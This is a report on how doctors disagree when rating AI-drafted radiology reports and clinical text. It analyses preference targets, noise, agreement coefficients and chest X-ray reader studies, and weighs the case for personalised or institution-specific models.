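# Expert disagreement about AI-written clinical text: the limits of a single evaluation target and the case for personalised models

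## How expert ratings become a single target

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use language models to draft text that a doctor then checks, signs and sends. To evaluate the drafts, developers ask doctors to judge them, and doctors who judge the same draft often disagree. Some disagree about the medicine, such as whether a follow-up scan is useful, while others agree about the medicine but prefer different writing. The common methods of scoring and training a model need one standard, a *preference target*, so developers have to construct one from conflicting verdicts. A proposed remedy is to construct several targets and fit a model to one hospital's conventions (institutional customisation) or to one clinician's judgement or style (personalisation). Whether this is worth doing depends on how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or places, because a model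 cannot adapt to verdicts that the same doctor might reverse on another day.

This report considers three kinds of clinical text. A radiology report has a findings part, which describes what the image shows, and an impression, which is a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. A visit note records what the patient reported, what the examination showed, and what the doctor concluded and plans to do. A reply to a patient message goes to someone who may not know any medical terms and may be frightened. A nine-word impression can suit a surgeon perfectly but would be a poor answer to the patient. A harder problem is that doctors disagree even when the kind of text and the reader stay the same.

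### Four ways of judging a draft

The simplest method is pairwise choice, in which a doctor sees two versions and picks the better one. This is much easier than writing down what a good version would be. Suppose ten doctors compare two drafts and six pick the shorter. The developer can keep all ten votes or record only that the shorter draft won, which makes a 6–4 split look the same as a 10–0 result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine conflicting preferences, notes that many prominent systems take the majority vote and treat the remaining votes as noise.

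For a numerical score, each doctor typically marks a draft from 1 to 5, and the developer averages the marks. Averaging also hides disagreement. A draft marked 5, 5, 1 and 1 gets the same average as a draft that all four doctors marked 3, even though half the doctors would happily sign the first draft and the other half would start again. Doctors may also differ in what they mean by a 3. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that the usual agreement statistics assume that raters interpret the steps of the scale in the same way. They also warn that a mean is not meaningful for ranked categories. They were writing about image quality, but the assumption is no safer for prose.

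Rubrics break the overall verdict into written criteria. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, review several that predate language models, including SaferDx, which has twelve questions about missed diagnoses, and PDQI-9, which has nine about the quality of a physician's note. In the strictest form, a doctor marks each criterion as met or not met, and the marks add up to a score. Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer, but they force small flaws to count fully or not at all. A rubric also makes part of the disagreement harder to see, because whoever writes the criteria and sets the points decides beforehand how much completeness matters relative to brevity. Med-HALT, a medical benchmark that Croxford and colleagues describe, gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.25 for a wrong one; a harsher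 penalty could change which model ranks first.

In the remaining method, a program scores the draft by comparing it with a reference text that a human wrote earlier, so no doctor is needed at the time of scoring. The ROUGE-L metric, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context. The preference target is then how one person wrote the text on one occasion. Croxford and colleagues object that such metrics cannot distinguish between the needs of different users.

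In one variant, a clinician edits the draft until it is acceptable, and the developer counts the changes. This count measures the *editing load*, and the reference text is the clinician's own edited version. Differences between individual clinicians remain in the data until someone averages the counts.

### From ratings to a trained model

A developer who only wants to compare systems can stop there and rank them by their scores. Training goes further, usually by way of a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human preferences. The developer collects pairwise choices, and fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into one score per option. The language model then learns to write text that earns a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work through,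 the result has a compact form:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible draft, and r is the reward. π_base is the probability that the model writes y before this training, and π\* is the probability afterwards. β sets how strongly the training favours high-reward drafts.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a short or a long version of an impression before training, and 60% of doctors prefer the short one. With Bradley–Terry scores that match this split, the odds of the short version after training are 1.5 to the power of β. The model then writes the short version 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the doctors' preferences, but 88% of the time when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. The doctors' preferences are the same in all three cases, but when β is 10 the model rarely writes the version that 40% of them prefer.

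The reward model in this procedure has no information about who gave each verdict. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's verdict but is not an input to the reward model. A radiologist's hospital, specialty and habits are all hidden context here. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines verdicts across hidden context by a rule equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that favours options with a high average rate of winning against the alternatives. Pooling verdicts therefore amounts to holding a vote, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way. A developer could customise the model by adding the hospital or the clinician as an input, so that this part of the context is no longer hidden.

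Annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness, so pooling their ratings can do harm. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two general-purpose datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of chatbot responses. By the paper's criteria, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences in length were a likely cause in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and annotator error in only 14% and 24%. Reward models trained on these data still favoured one response about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed, even when trained on every individual vote.

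That is decent evidence against the theory that annotators disagree because they are careless. But the annotators were not clinicians, and chatbot users presumably disagree about length more readily than radiologists disagree about nodules. Researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from reading the text pairs, and did not go back to the annotators to check whether those who preferred short answers in the first round still did in the second.

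### Judgement, style and noise

One sentence from a radiology report is enough to show the different things a vote can express: "There is a 6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe; I recommend follow-up CT in 6 months." Below are three rewrites, with a count of how many of the original's 18 words each keeps in order, which is roughly what ROUGE-L measures.

| Rewrite | What changed | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
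| There is a 6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe; I recommend follow-up CT in 12 months. | The advice | 17 |
| 6 mm right upper lobe nodule. Recommend follow-up CT in 6 months. | The style | 11 |
| A 6 mm nodule is present in the right upper lobe; I recommend follow-up CT in 6 months. | Next to nothing | 16 |

A doctor who rejects the 12-month version is exercising *medical judgement* about what is true, important or advisable for the patient. A doctor who prefers the telegraphic version has a *stylistic preference*, since the size, place and advice are unchanged. When a whole department writes that way, the style is a *reporting convention*. Probably no doctor would care about the last rewrite. A doctor forced to choose between it and the original may well choose differently next week, so a model trained on that choice would be learning from random noise.

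The word counts rank the rewrite that delays the patient's scan by six months as closest to the original, and the harmless change of style as furthest from it. Scoring against a reference text can therefore penalise a harmless difference more than one that affects the patient's care, even when the reference is correct.

The line between judgement and style is not always this clear. If "I recommend" is changed to "consider", some doctors will see a politer phrase with the same meaning, and others will see weaker advice that a busy family doctor might skip. They disagree about whether the change is medical or only stylistic. Hedging, emphasis and the order of findings all raise the same problem, so the share of disagreement that a study reports as "purely stylistic" depends on who did the sorting.

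The last rewrite in the table introduces the idea of noise. The usual terms for it come from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which defines it as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain its sources with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be harsher on average (*level noise*), the same judge may be harsher when tired (*occasion noise*), and the two may rank the cases differently because a generally tough judge goes easy on certain offences (*pattern noise*). Among doctors rating drafts, there is level noise when one doctor gives every draft a point less than the others do, occasion noise when the same doctor gives the same draft a 4 before lunch and a 2 at the end of clinic, and pattern noise when one doctor marks down only the drafts that recommend more scans.

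The book's breakdown of noise differs slightly from the summary's. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give it as an equation: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². If level noise is 3 points and pattern noise is 4, system noise is 5. Pattern noise here includes occasion noise, so Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, divide it into a stable part and an occasion part. They illustrate both with patients who have chest pain. A doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer now sends every farmer for an angiogram, which is stable pattern noise. When the same doctor is running late and tells another patient that it is probably a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

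To tell a doctor's inconsistency from disagreement between doctors, a study has to ask the same doctor about the same case more than once. Few studies do, perhaps because experts' time is expensive and repeat ratings seem wasteful. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey by Rutkow in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. If the surgeons had answered only once, the survey could not have distinguished this inconsistency from differences of opinion between surgeons.

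A *stable difference* is one that would reappear on a repeat rating. Level noise meets this definition but is of little use for customising text, because a doctor who marks every draft one point lower than a colleague still ranks the drafts in the same order and so wants the same one. This kind of difference in leniency affects average scores and rubric pass rates, but not pairwise choices. A customised model could instead use the stable part of pattern noise, which is an individual doctor's consistent preference for certain kinds of text.

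Describing expert disagreement as noise works against the case for personalised models, because it counts as error the differences that such models would try to keep. Sibony and Sunstein recommend averaging several judgements, which is sound advice if there is a right answer that the judges miss in different directions. But they also say that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes. Averaging may well improve the follow-up interval that five radiologists recommend for a nodule, but if their tastes in sentence length differ, the average may be a length that none of them would choose.

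The same ambiguity appears in rubric studies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses a large dataset in which doctors mark AI answers to health questions against written criteria. HealthBench's developers had attributed the doctors' disagreement to many causes, including tolerance for risk (judgement), communication style (style) and unclear wording in the criteria (neither). Borgohain and Mariathas can match level noise to differences between physicians, but they cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise in the remaining variation.

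### Measuring agreement

Most studies summarise disagreement in a single coefficient, and the choice of coefficient can reverse the result. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 AI-drafted notes and flag those with a serious omission. Each flags 5 notes, with no overlap.

*Raw agreement* is the share of notes on which the verdicts match. The two doctors agree on 90% of the notes, the 90 that both passed. A figure this high can be misleading, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time, whatever they are reading.

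*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each doctor kept to their own rate of flagging. Here pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. With two raters and a yes-or-no verdict, it behaves much like kappa, and in this example it is also about −0.05.

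*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that raters who put nearly everything in one category are probably not guessing much. This gives pₑ = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of flagging. Here pₑ is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.89.

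Two variations on the example show what drives the gap.

| Flags per doctor, of 100 notes | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AC1 and kappa are equal when flags and passes are equally common. When flags are rare, AC1 is almost the same for two doctors who never flag the same note as for two who share most of their flags, whereas kappa is near zero for the first pair and respectable for the second.

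Researchers disagree about which of them is right. Gwet presents a table much like the first row, in which the raters agree 94% of the time but never on the rare verdict, and a kappa-type coefficient is slightly negative. He takes it as obvious that these raters are reliable and that the older coefficient is broken. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, considers two annotators who each mark about 200 words in a text of 19,000 and never mark the same word. They agree on 98% of the text, and he takes it as obvious that this is no evidence of reliability.

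Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa. They base this on a case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But one evaluator put all 57 trials in the same category, while the others found four and six exceptions. This is good agreement only if nobody needs the exceptions. With clinical drafts somebody usually does, because the rare flagged note is the one that could hurt a patient, so kappa's low value describes the agreement better than AC1's high one.

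Gwet also assumes that a rater who is not guessing is correct. Two raters who are both certain can therefore never disagree in his model, and the relevant cells of his table hold zeros. This assumption may suit a diagnosis with a definite answer, but the model cannot represent two experienced doctors who are each quite sure what a good clinical note looks like but disagree with each other.

A kappa from one study is not comparable with an AC1 from another, and the verbal labels often attached to these numbers add to the confusion. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of clinicians' ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which made agreement "moderate" by one coefficient and "substantial" by the other. The labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who conceded that their cut-off points were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics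 and estimation of common AC1*. Geijer and colleagues note that even two kappas from different studies can be compared only broadly, because kappa depends so heavily on how common each verdict is. Reporting how many items each doctor flagged, and how many they both flagged, would settle most of these questions in one line.

When each doctor rates each item only once, no agreement coefficient can separate stable differences between doctors from noise. Two doctors with consistent but opposite rating habits can produce the same kappa as two who are guessing, but a personalised model can learn only from the first pair.

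### The argument for customisation

The case for fitting models to hospitals or clinicians rests on four premises:

1. Experts disagree about the same AI-written text.
2. Part of that disagreement is a stable difference between people or places.
3. A single preference target loses something that matters.
4. Customisation recovers it at an acceptable cost.

The three premises are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Having several doctors rate the same drafts is enough to establish the first. The second needs repeat ratings, or at least evidence that a doctor's habits recur on new cases. The third needs evidence of a consequence, such as time spent editing, a misread report or a patient who did not understand the reply. A doctor's stable preference for "is present" over "there is" would satisfy the second premise but provide no evidence for the third.

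The fourth requires comparing a customised model with a good shared one, because outperforming a model built on carelessly pooled ratings would show only that the pooling was poor. Customisation also requires ratings or edits from each clinician and checks on many versions of a model instead of one, and a model may learn a doctor's mistakes along with the doctor's phrasing.

The cases that follow test these premises, beginning with radiologists who compared AI-written and human-written reports of the same chest X-rays.

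## Radiologists comparing AI and human chest X-ray reports

In 2023 researchers at Google built Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes findings and an impression from a single chest X-ray. They asked radiologists to compare its reports with the original reports written by human radiologists. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), and then in revised form in *Nature Medicine* as *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The model is now old, but the study is still a useful starting point because its radiologists disagreed a great deal and did two different tasks on the same cases.

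In the preprint, 304 of the cases came from a US hospital and 250 from a hospital group in India. Most were abnormal. The researchers call the US cases intensive care cases but also say the dataset came from an emergency department. Sixteen radiologists, all in India, did the rating, with two assigned to each case.

In the preference task, a radiologist saw the X-ray and both reports, without knowing which was the model's, and picked the more useful one or called them equivalent. In the error-correction task, the radiologist saw one report and marked any passage they disagreed with. For each one, they gave a reason (the finding was absent, in the wrong place or of the wrong severity), wrote a replacement, and said whether the error was clinically significant, meaning it could harm the patient or change a treatment decision.

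### One radiologist or both

In the journal version, at least half of the panel judged the AI report equivalent or preferable to the human one in 56.1% of intensive-care cases and 77.7% of cases from other inpatients and outpatients. The figure was 94% for X-rays that showed no relevant abnormality. A normal chest X-ray needs only a few sentences, so radiologists have less to disagree about.

The preprint's headline result is instead that at least one of the two radiologists preferred the AI report in over 60% of cases in each country. The abstract uses the word "preferred", but the results also count verdicts of "equivalent". This criterion is very lenient. Both radiologists preferred the human report in 38% of abnormal US cases, so at least one rated the AI report equivalent or better in the other 62%. At least one did so in about 90% of normal US cases, which makes roughly 65% of US cases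 overall. However, only 43% of individual US verdicts rated the AI report equivalent or better. With two radiologists per case, that 43% must be halfway between the share of cases where at least one gave such a verdict and the share where both did, so both did in about 21% of cases.

| AI report preferred or equivalent | US cases in the preprint | Two unrelated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of individual verdicts | 43% | 43% |
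| At least one of two radiologists | about 65% | 68% |
| Both radiologists | about 21% | 18% |

The last column shows what would happen if each radiologist favoured the AI report 43% of the time, regardless of the case. At least one radiologist would still favour it in 68% of cases, so a figure over 60% is not evidence that the radiologists agreed. The human reports do even better by the same criterion, with at least one radiologist preferring them in about 79% of the US cases. The journal's "half or more" criterion is stricter and uses a larger panel, but it still counts an even split as a success for the AI.

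By these estimates, the two radiologists disagreed on about 44% of the US cases, compared with the 49% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Anyone training a model on these verdicts would have no majority verdict to use for those cases.

An Australian pilot with the same blinded choice had a similar result. In *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues gave 120 pairs of reports to three consultant radiologists at one hospital in Brisbane. The radiologists preferred the AI report or judged the two equivalent in 43% of ratings, but all three agreed on only 36% of the pairs (kappa 0.128). Because they all work at the same hospital, differences between institutions are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The radiologists tended to choose human reports for completeness and precision, and AI reports for readability. Two radiologists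 who read an X-ray identically could therefore still prefer different reports, if one cares more about completeness and the other about readability.

### Errors in the human originals

The error-correction task gives better evidence of disagreement about medicine, because raters had to say what was wrong. In the preprint, raters objected to something in more than 10% of the human reports on abnormal X-rays. On abnormal US cases, they found an average of 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per human report. On abnormal Indian cases, they found slightly fewer in the AI reports, with an average of 0.09 against 0.11 in the human reports.

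The journal version has much higher error rates than the preprint. Among inpatients and outpatients, 24.8% of cases had a clinically significant error in both reports, 22.8% only in the AI report and 14.0% only in the human one. That means 38.8% of the human reports had such an error. In the preprint, the average was 0.11 per human report, so a typical reader can have faulted at most 11% of them. The difference is more likely to come from a change in the panel, or in the rule for combining its objections, than from worse human reports. If one objection is enough to count a report as faulty, adding readers tends to raise the share counted as faulty.

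The original human-written reports are an unreliable preference target. Flamingo-CXR was trained to imitate them and automatically scored against them, yet other radiologists would have corrected a fair number of them.

Some of those corrections may be wrong. Tanno and colleagues present one case as a human error that the model avoided. The original report described "stable marked cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), while the model's report described the heart's outline as "top normal". The rater preferred the model's description and attributed the apparent enlargement to the patient's position. But the word "stable" suggests that the original radiologist had compared the image with an earlier one, and the rater had no earlier image.

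Throughout the study, raters saw one frontal X-ray, while the original radiologists also had the patient's history and previous scans. More than half of the exams in the US dataset have an earlier scan, and the error form had no separate category for comparisons that a rater could not check, so these fell under "incorrect finding". The researchers had trained the model only on reports that don't mention earlier scans, to stop it from inventing comparisons. Human reports were therefore more open than the model's to objections that a rater with the full file might not have raised.

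The model's lower score on US cases than on Indian ones is just as hard to interpret. The US originals are more detailed and less templated, and the raters all worked in India. The lower score could come from harder X-rays, better originals, weaker AI reports or raters who were used to a different reporting convention. Isolating the last factor would require reports that differ in convention but not in findings, such as the rewritten ones in *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026).

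### Correcting a draft for someone else

For cases where a rater had corrected the AI report, Tanno and colleagues also inserted the corrections and asked other radiologists to compare the result with the original human report. At least one of two radiologists preferred the corrected AI report or called it equivalent in 80% of the Indian cases, up from 63% without the corrections, and in 66% of the US cases, up from 54%.

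One expert's edits helped, but in a third of the US cases both of the next two experts still preferred the original. Some of the edits were poor. One rater replaced a whole sentence with "Cardiomegaly", and the researchers note that such edits could make a report more correct but unnatural to read. They acknowledge that over-reliance on the draft may also have contributed to the preference for the original.

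They were early in proposing customisation as a remedy. They argue that what a report should contain depends on the clinical setting, and that nobody will be able to collect a large training set for every setting. They suggest letting users steer the model with written instructions, and adapting it from a small amount of data, either by putting examples in the prompt or by retraining a small part of the model. They tested neither, though other researchers have since compared a custom model with a generic one on CT impressions. The study's results give more support for fitting a model to a setting than for fitting it to a person. Scores differed between the two datasets, but the study had no repeat ratings and did not report whether any one radiologist kept asking for the same things.

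### A study that excluded style

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a reader study that avoids two of these problems. The study tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on the clinic's own X-rays, on 600 of the clinic's cases. The nine radiologists who reviewed the reports saw the previous X-ray where there was one, and were explicitly told not to make stylistic changes. Two senior radiologists and one resident (a radiologist in training) reviewed each report without knowing whether a human or the model had written it. They corrected sentences, added missing ones, and scored the report 1 if it had a critical error, 2 if it had only minor errors and 3 if it was acceptable as written.

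On average, the model came close to the humans. Reviewers accepted 97.4% of its sentences and 97.7% of the human ones, and found critical errors in 4.6% of its reports and 3.0% of the human reports. But the reviewers often disagreed about which reports had critical errors.

Sharma and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.44 for the scores and call this moderate agreement. Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, and it is 1 when the rankings are identical. With three raters, it averages about 0.33 even when they rank at random. The standard formula (3W − 1) / 2 converts 0.44 to an average correlation of about 0.16 between pairs of raters. This figure is approximate because many scores are tied, but it indicates weaker agreement than "moderate" implies.

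Agreement on specific corrections was lower still. Reviewers flagged 671 faulty sentences or omissions, and in 82% of cases only one of the three reviewers objected. Even this overstates the agreement, because reviewers who changed the same sentence in different ways counted as agreeing. In one AI report, two reviewers found a critical error in the reported position of a catheter. One said its tip was in a vein behind the collarbone, and the other said it looped up into the neck. The third reviewer accepted the report unchanged.

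Part of that 82% is due to flags being rare, since the calculation excludes the sentences that every reviewer accepted, which were almost all of them. Still, the result is hard to attribute to taste. Sharma and colleagues cite radiologists' varied reporting styles as a reason to expect such disagreement, which is a little odd because they had told reviewers to disregard style. Some reviewers may not have followed that instruction, but many of the examples are about where a tube ends or whether an opacity is present.

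Other examples are harder to classify. One reviewer added a healed arm fracture to a human-written report, a second added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and a third changed nothing. The reviewers may have read the X-ray the same way and disagreed only about what to include in the report. That disagreement could come from medical judgement about importance or from habits learned in training.

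The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case in which someone had flagged a critical error, and decided by majority. The share of AI reports free of critical errors rose from 95.3% to 96.9%, and the share of human reports from 97.0% to 98.8%, so they must have rejected some of the original flags. Those flags are a bad basis for personalisation. However, the review could only raise the shares, because the seniors did not re-examine the cases that nobody had flagged.

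The one systematic difference between reviewer groups was in how they rated errors. Residents more often called an error critical and senior radiologists more often called it minor, though both groups accepted a similar share of reports. This difference could well be stable, but it is mostly level noise (variation in how severe reviewers are on average), so it is little help in customising drafts.

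### The effect of the question

Three more recent studies suggest that agreement between radiologists depends heavily on what researchers ask them. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists put AI-generated reports in the same risk category only 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.303. When they assessed only the safety of the abnormal findings, their labels matched in every case. Kappa is undefined for that comparison, which happens when both raters put every case in the same category, so the perfect agreement may only mean that the question was too easy to reveal any difference.

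Radiologists seem to disagree especially about omissions. In *RadRef* (2026), which introduces an automatic metric that needs no reference text, two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 200 reports. Their results for omissions had a rank correlation of 0.386 with each other, and the metric's correlation with the radiologists was 0.295, with wide and overlapping error margins. If two radiologists agree this weakly about what is missing, researchers will struggle to show that any metric detects omissions accurately.

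The threshold for an acceptable report also affects the ranking. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three thoracic radiologists judged six sets of human and AI reports on the same 478 patients. Moving from a standard to a stringent criterion cut the share of acceptable reports by 16 to 31 percentage points and reversed the order of two sets. A radiologist whose own criterion was closer to the stringent one would therefore rank those two sets differently from a more lenient colleague, even if they agreed on the quality of every report.

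### Country and experience

None of these studies shows whether doctors in different countries want different text. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, but using answers to patients instead of radiology reports. They took questions from a medical forum on Reddit and collected three answers to each, from GPT-4.0, Meta AI and a verified physician. Fifty-two physicians from several regions each ranked the answers to three questions without knowing the sources.

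The physicians mostly agreed in ranking the AI answers above the human ones. GPT-4.0's answers had an average rank of 1.63 (1 is best), Meta AI's 1.83 and the human physicians' 2.53. The human answers came last in every region and at every level of experience. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the AI answers' fluency, organisation and formatting may explain the preference, so it could be largely stylistic.

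The regional differences are much weaker evidence. Meta AI ranked ahead of GPT-4.0 in Europe, but Europe had only one physician, whose average rank for Meta AI is 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text. The comparison between North America and Asia is more informative. GPT-4.0's average rank was 1.55 among the 25 physicians in North America and 1.91 among the 8 in Asia, a gap of about two standard errors if every ranking is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because each physician contributed three rankings and physicians saw different questions.

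Experience made no clear difference either. GPT-4.0's average rank was 1.58 among physicians with under 5 years in practice and 1.56 among those with 10 to 15 years. For the nine physicians with more than 15 years, the paper gives an average of 1.75 for AI answers, without naming the model, and 2.62 for human ones. Brooks and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the differences descriptive. Their data are too limited to support their conclusion that region and experience influence physicians' views and that AI should be tailored to specific groups.

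A better test would combine the strengths of the two designs by having radiologists in India and the US rate both countries' reports, with the earlier scans available, and rate some again a few weeks later. If each group consistently preferred its own country's way of reporting, that would be good evidence for tailoring models to location.

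## The same findings written to different conventions

A radiologist who prefers one report to another may be reacting to the findings or to the writing, and in most comparisons both differ. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Daniel Jeong and colleagues hold the findings constant by using a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in a different style with the same medical content. They then score unchanged AI reports against both versions. If the rewrites are faithful, any change in score comes from the style of the human report. The experiment tests automatic metrics and does not measure which version radiologists prefer.

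### What can vary

With the help of a radiologist, the researchers sorted the differences between reports into four dimensions.

| Dimension | One way of writing | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | "LUNGS: Well expanded and clear." | "The lungs are well expanded and clear." |
| Completeness | Trachea, lungs, heart and bones each described as normal | No acute abnormality |
| Granularity | Nodule in the anterior segment of the right upper lobe | Nodule in the right lung |
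| Language | "worrisome for pulmonary embolism" | "concerning for pulmonary embolism" |

Each dimension except completeness covers more than one habit. Organisation includes whether a comparison with an earlier scan goes in the findings or the impression. Granularity includes whether the radiologist gives a measurement, such as a heart width of 0.55 times the chest width, or writes "mild cardiomegaly". Language includes the choice between "no pleural effusion" and "pleural spaces are clear". Some habits can be changed in either direction, so the taxonomy has 12 kinds of rewrite.

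Some of these differences affect more than style. A surgeon about to remove the nodule would like to know which segment it is in. Even the examples that the researchers gave the language model are debatable. One changes "query pneumonia" to "suggestive of pneumonia", which sounds more certain. Another calls the outline of the heart normal where the original findings called it unchanged since an earlier scan, but an abnormal outline can also be unchanged.

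### Rewriting and checking

The rewriting method, ReREF, is a loop between two copies of OpenAI's o3 model:

1. The generator receives a report and a target style, with instructions to add no new information and to change as little else as possible. It writes new findings and a new impression.
2. The verifier compares them with the original. It checks that the medical content is the same and that the style has changed as intended.
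3. If either check fails, the generator tries again, up to five times.
4. The verifier also marks rewrites that are impossible without inventing something. A report with no measurements, for example, cannot become one with measurements.

A model that checks its own work may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, so 13 board-certified radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged 89.4% of the pairs clinically equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in another 9.4%, so 98.8% had no difference likely to change the patient's care. The other six pairs had a major discrepancy. In 92.7% of pairs, the rewritten report was at least as realistic as the original.

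These are the verdicts after tie-breaks. Two radiologists rated each item, a third joined if they disagreed, and a fourth decided if all three gave different answers. The first two agreed on equivalence for only 68.5% of the pairs and on realism for 59.1% of the reports. Chance agreement accounts for much of the 68.5%, because most verdicts were "equivalent". Even if the first two radiologists had both objected to all 51 pairs that ended up with a discrepancy label, kappa would be only about 0.2.

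That is low for raters who had a written definition. Under the guide, two reports could be equivalent even if one listed only the key abnormalities or replaced a measurement with "moderate". So the 98.8% is partly a result of the definition, and the radiologists still disagreed on nearly a third of the pairs. Most of these disagreements were probably about whether a small difference was worth mentioning, which matters little for the patient. But they suggest that experts don't agree on where medical content ends and style begins, and a developer who wants to personalise only style would need an agreed boundary.

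The guide also asked whether a *treating physician* would make the same decisions from either report. Radiologists answered on the physicians' behalf.

### From 0.833 to 0

The effect on scoring is easiest to see in a single case, scored with a metric from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*. GREEN uses a language model to list the findings on which the AI report and the reference match, and the errors that could affect treatment. The score is then

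GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches.

The AI model CheXagent wrote a report that missed a stable granuloma (a small and usually harmless scar) in the left lung but correctly reported no other abnormalities in the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Its GREEN score against the original reference was 0.833, or 5/6, which fits five matched findings and one error. Jeong's team then scored the same report against a rewritten reference that a radiologist had checked. The rewrite still mentioned the granuloma but condensed the normal findings into a broader summary. GREEN matched none of the AI report's more specific statements to this summary, so the score fell to 0.

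Much of the fall would have remained even if GREEN had recognised the summary, because one match and one error give a score of 0.5. The AI report scored higher against the longer reference because it had more chances to be right about healthy anatomy. It isn't obvious that 0.833 was the fairer score, since five correct statements about normal structures nearly hid a missed abnormality.

### When the ranking changes

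A developer comparing models can tolerate lower scores if every model loses the same amount. To find out whether they do, Jeong and colleagues ran nine open-source models on four chest X-ray datasets, 13,533 exams in all, and scored the findings sections with nine metrics. For every kind of rewrite, they calculated how much each model's average score changed on each dataset. They divided each change by the metric's normal spread between models and datasets to make the metrics comparable.

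The table gives the interquartile range of these changes, which is the spread of the middle 50% of values. It would be zero if every score changed by the same amount, so it measures how unevenly a rewrite affects the models and datasets.

| Metric | What it compares | Average over rewrites | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | Abnormal findings, weighted by severity | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | Matched findings and errors | 0.25 | 0.74 |
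| RaTEScore | Medical terms, by similarity | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | A combination of other metrics | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Medical terms and their relations | 0.74 | 1.54 |

Some of the unevenness arises because models also differ in their usual wording. On one dataset, a rewrite merged separate remarks about the heart and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) into one remark about the "cardiomediastinal silhouette". Under RadCliQ-v1, this raised MedVersa's score by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma-4B's by 0.13, though neither model's ability to read X-rays had changed. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on that dataset, and MedGemma-4B uses it in 0.7%.

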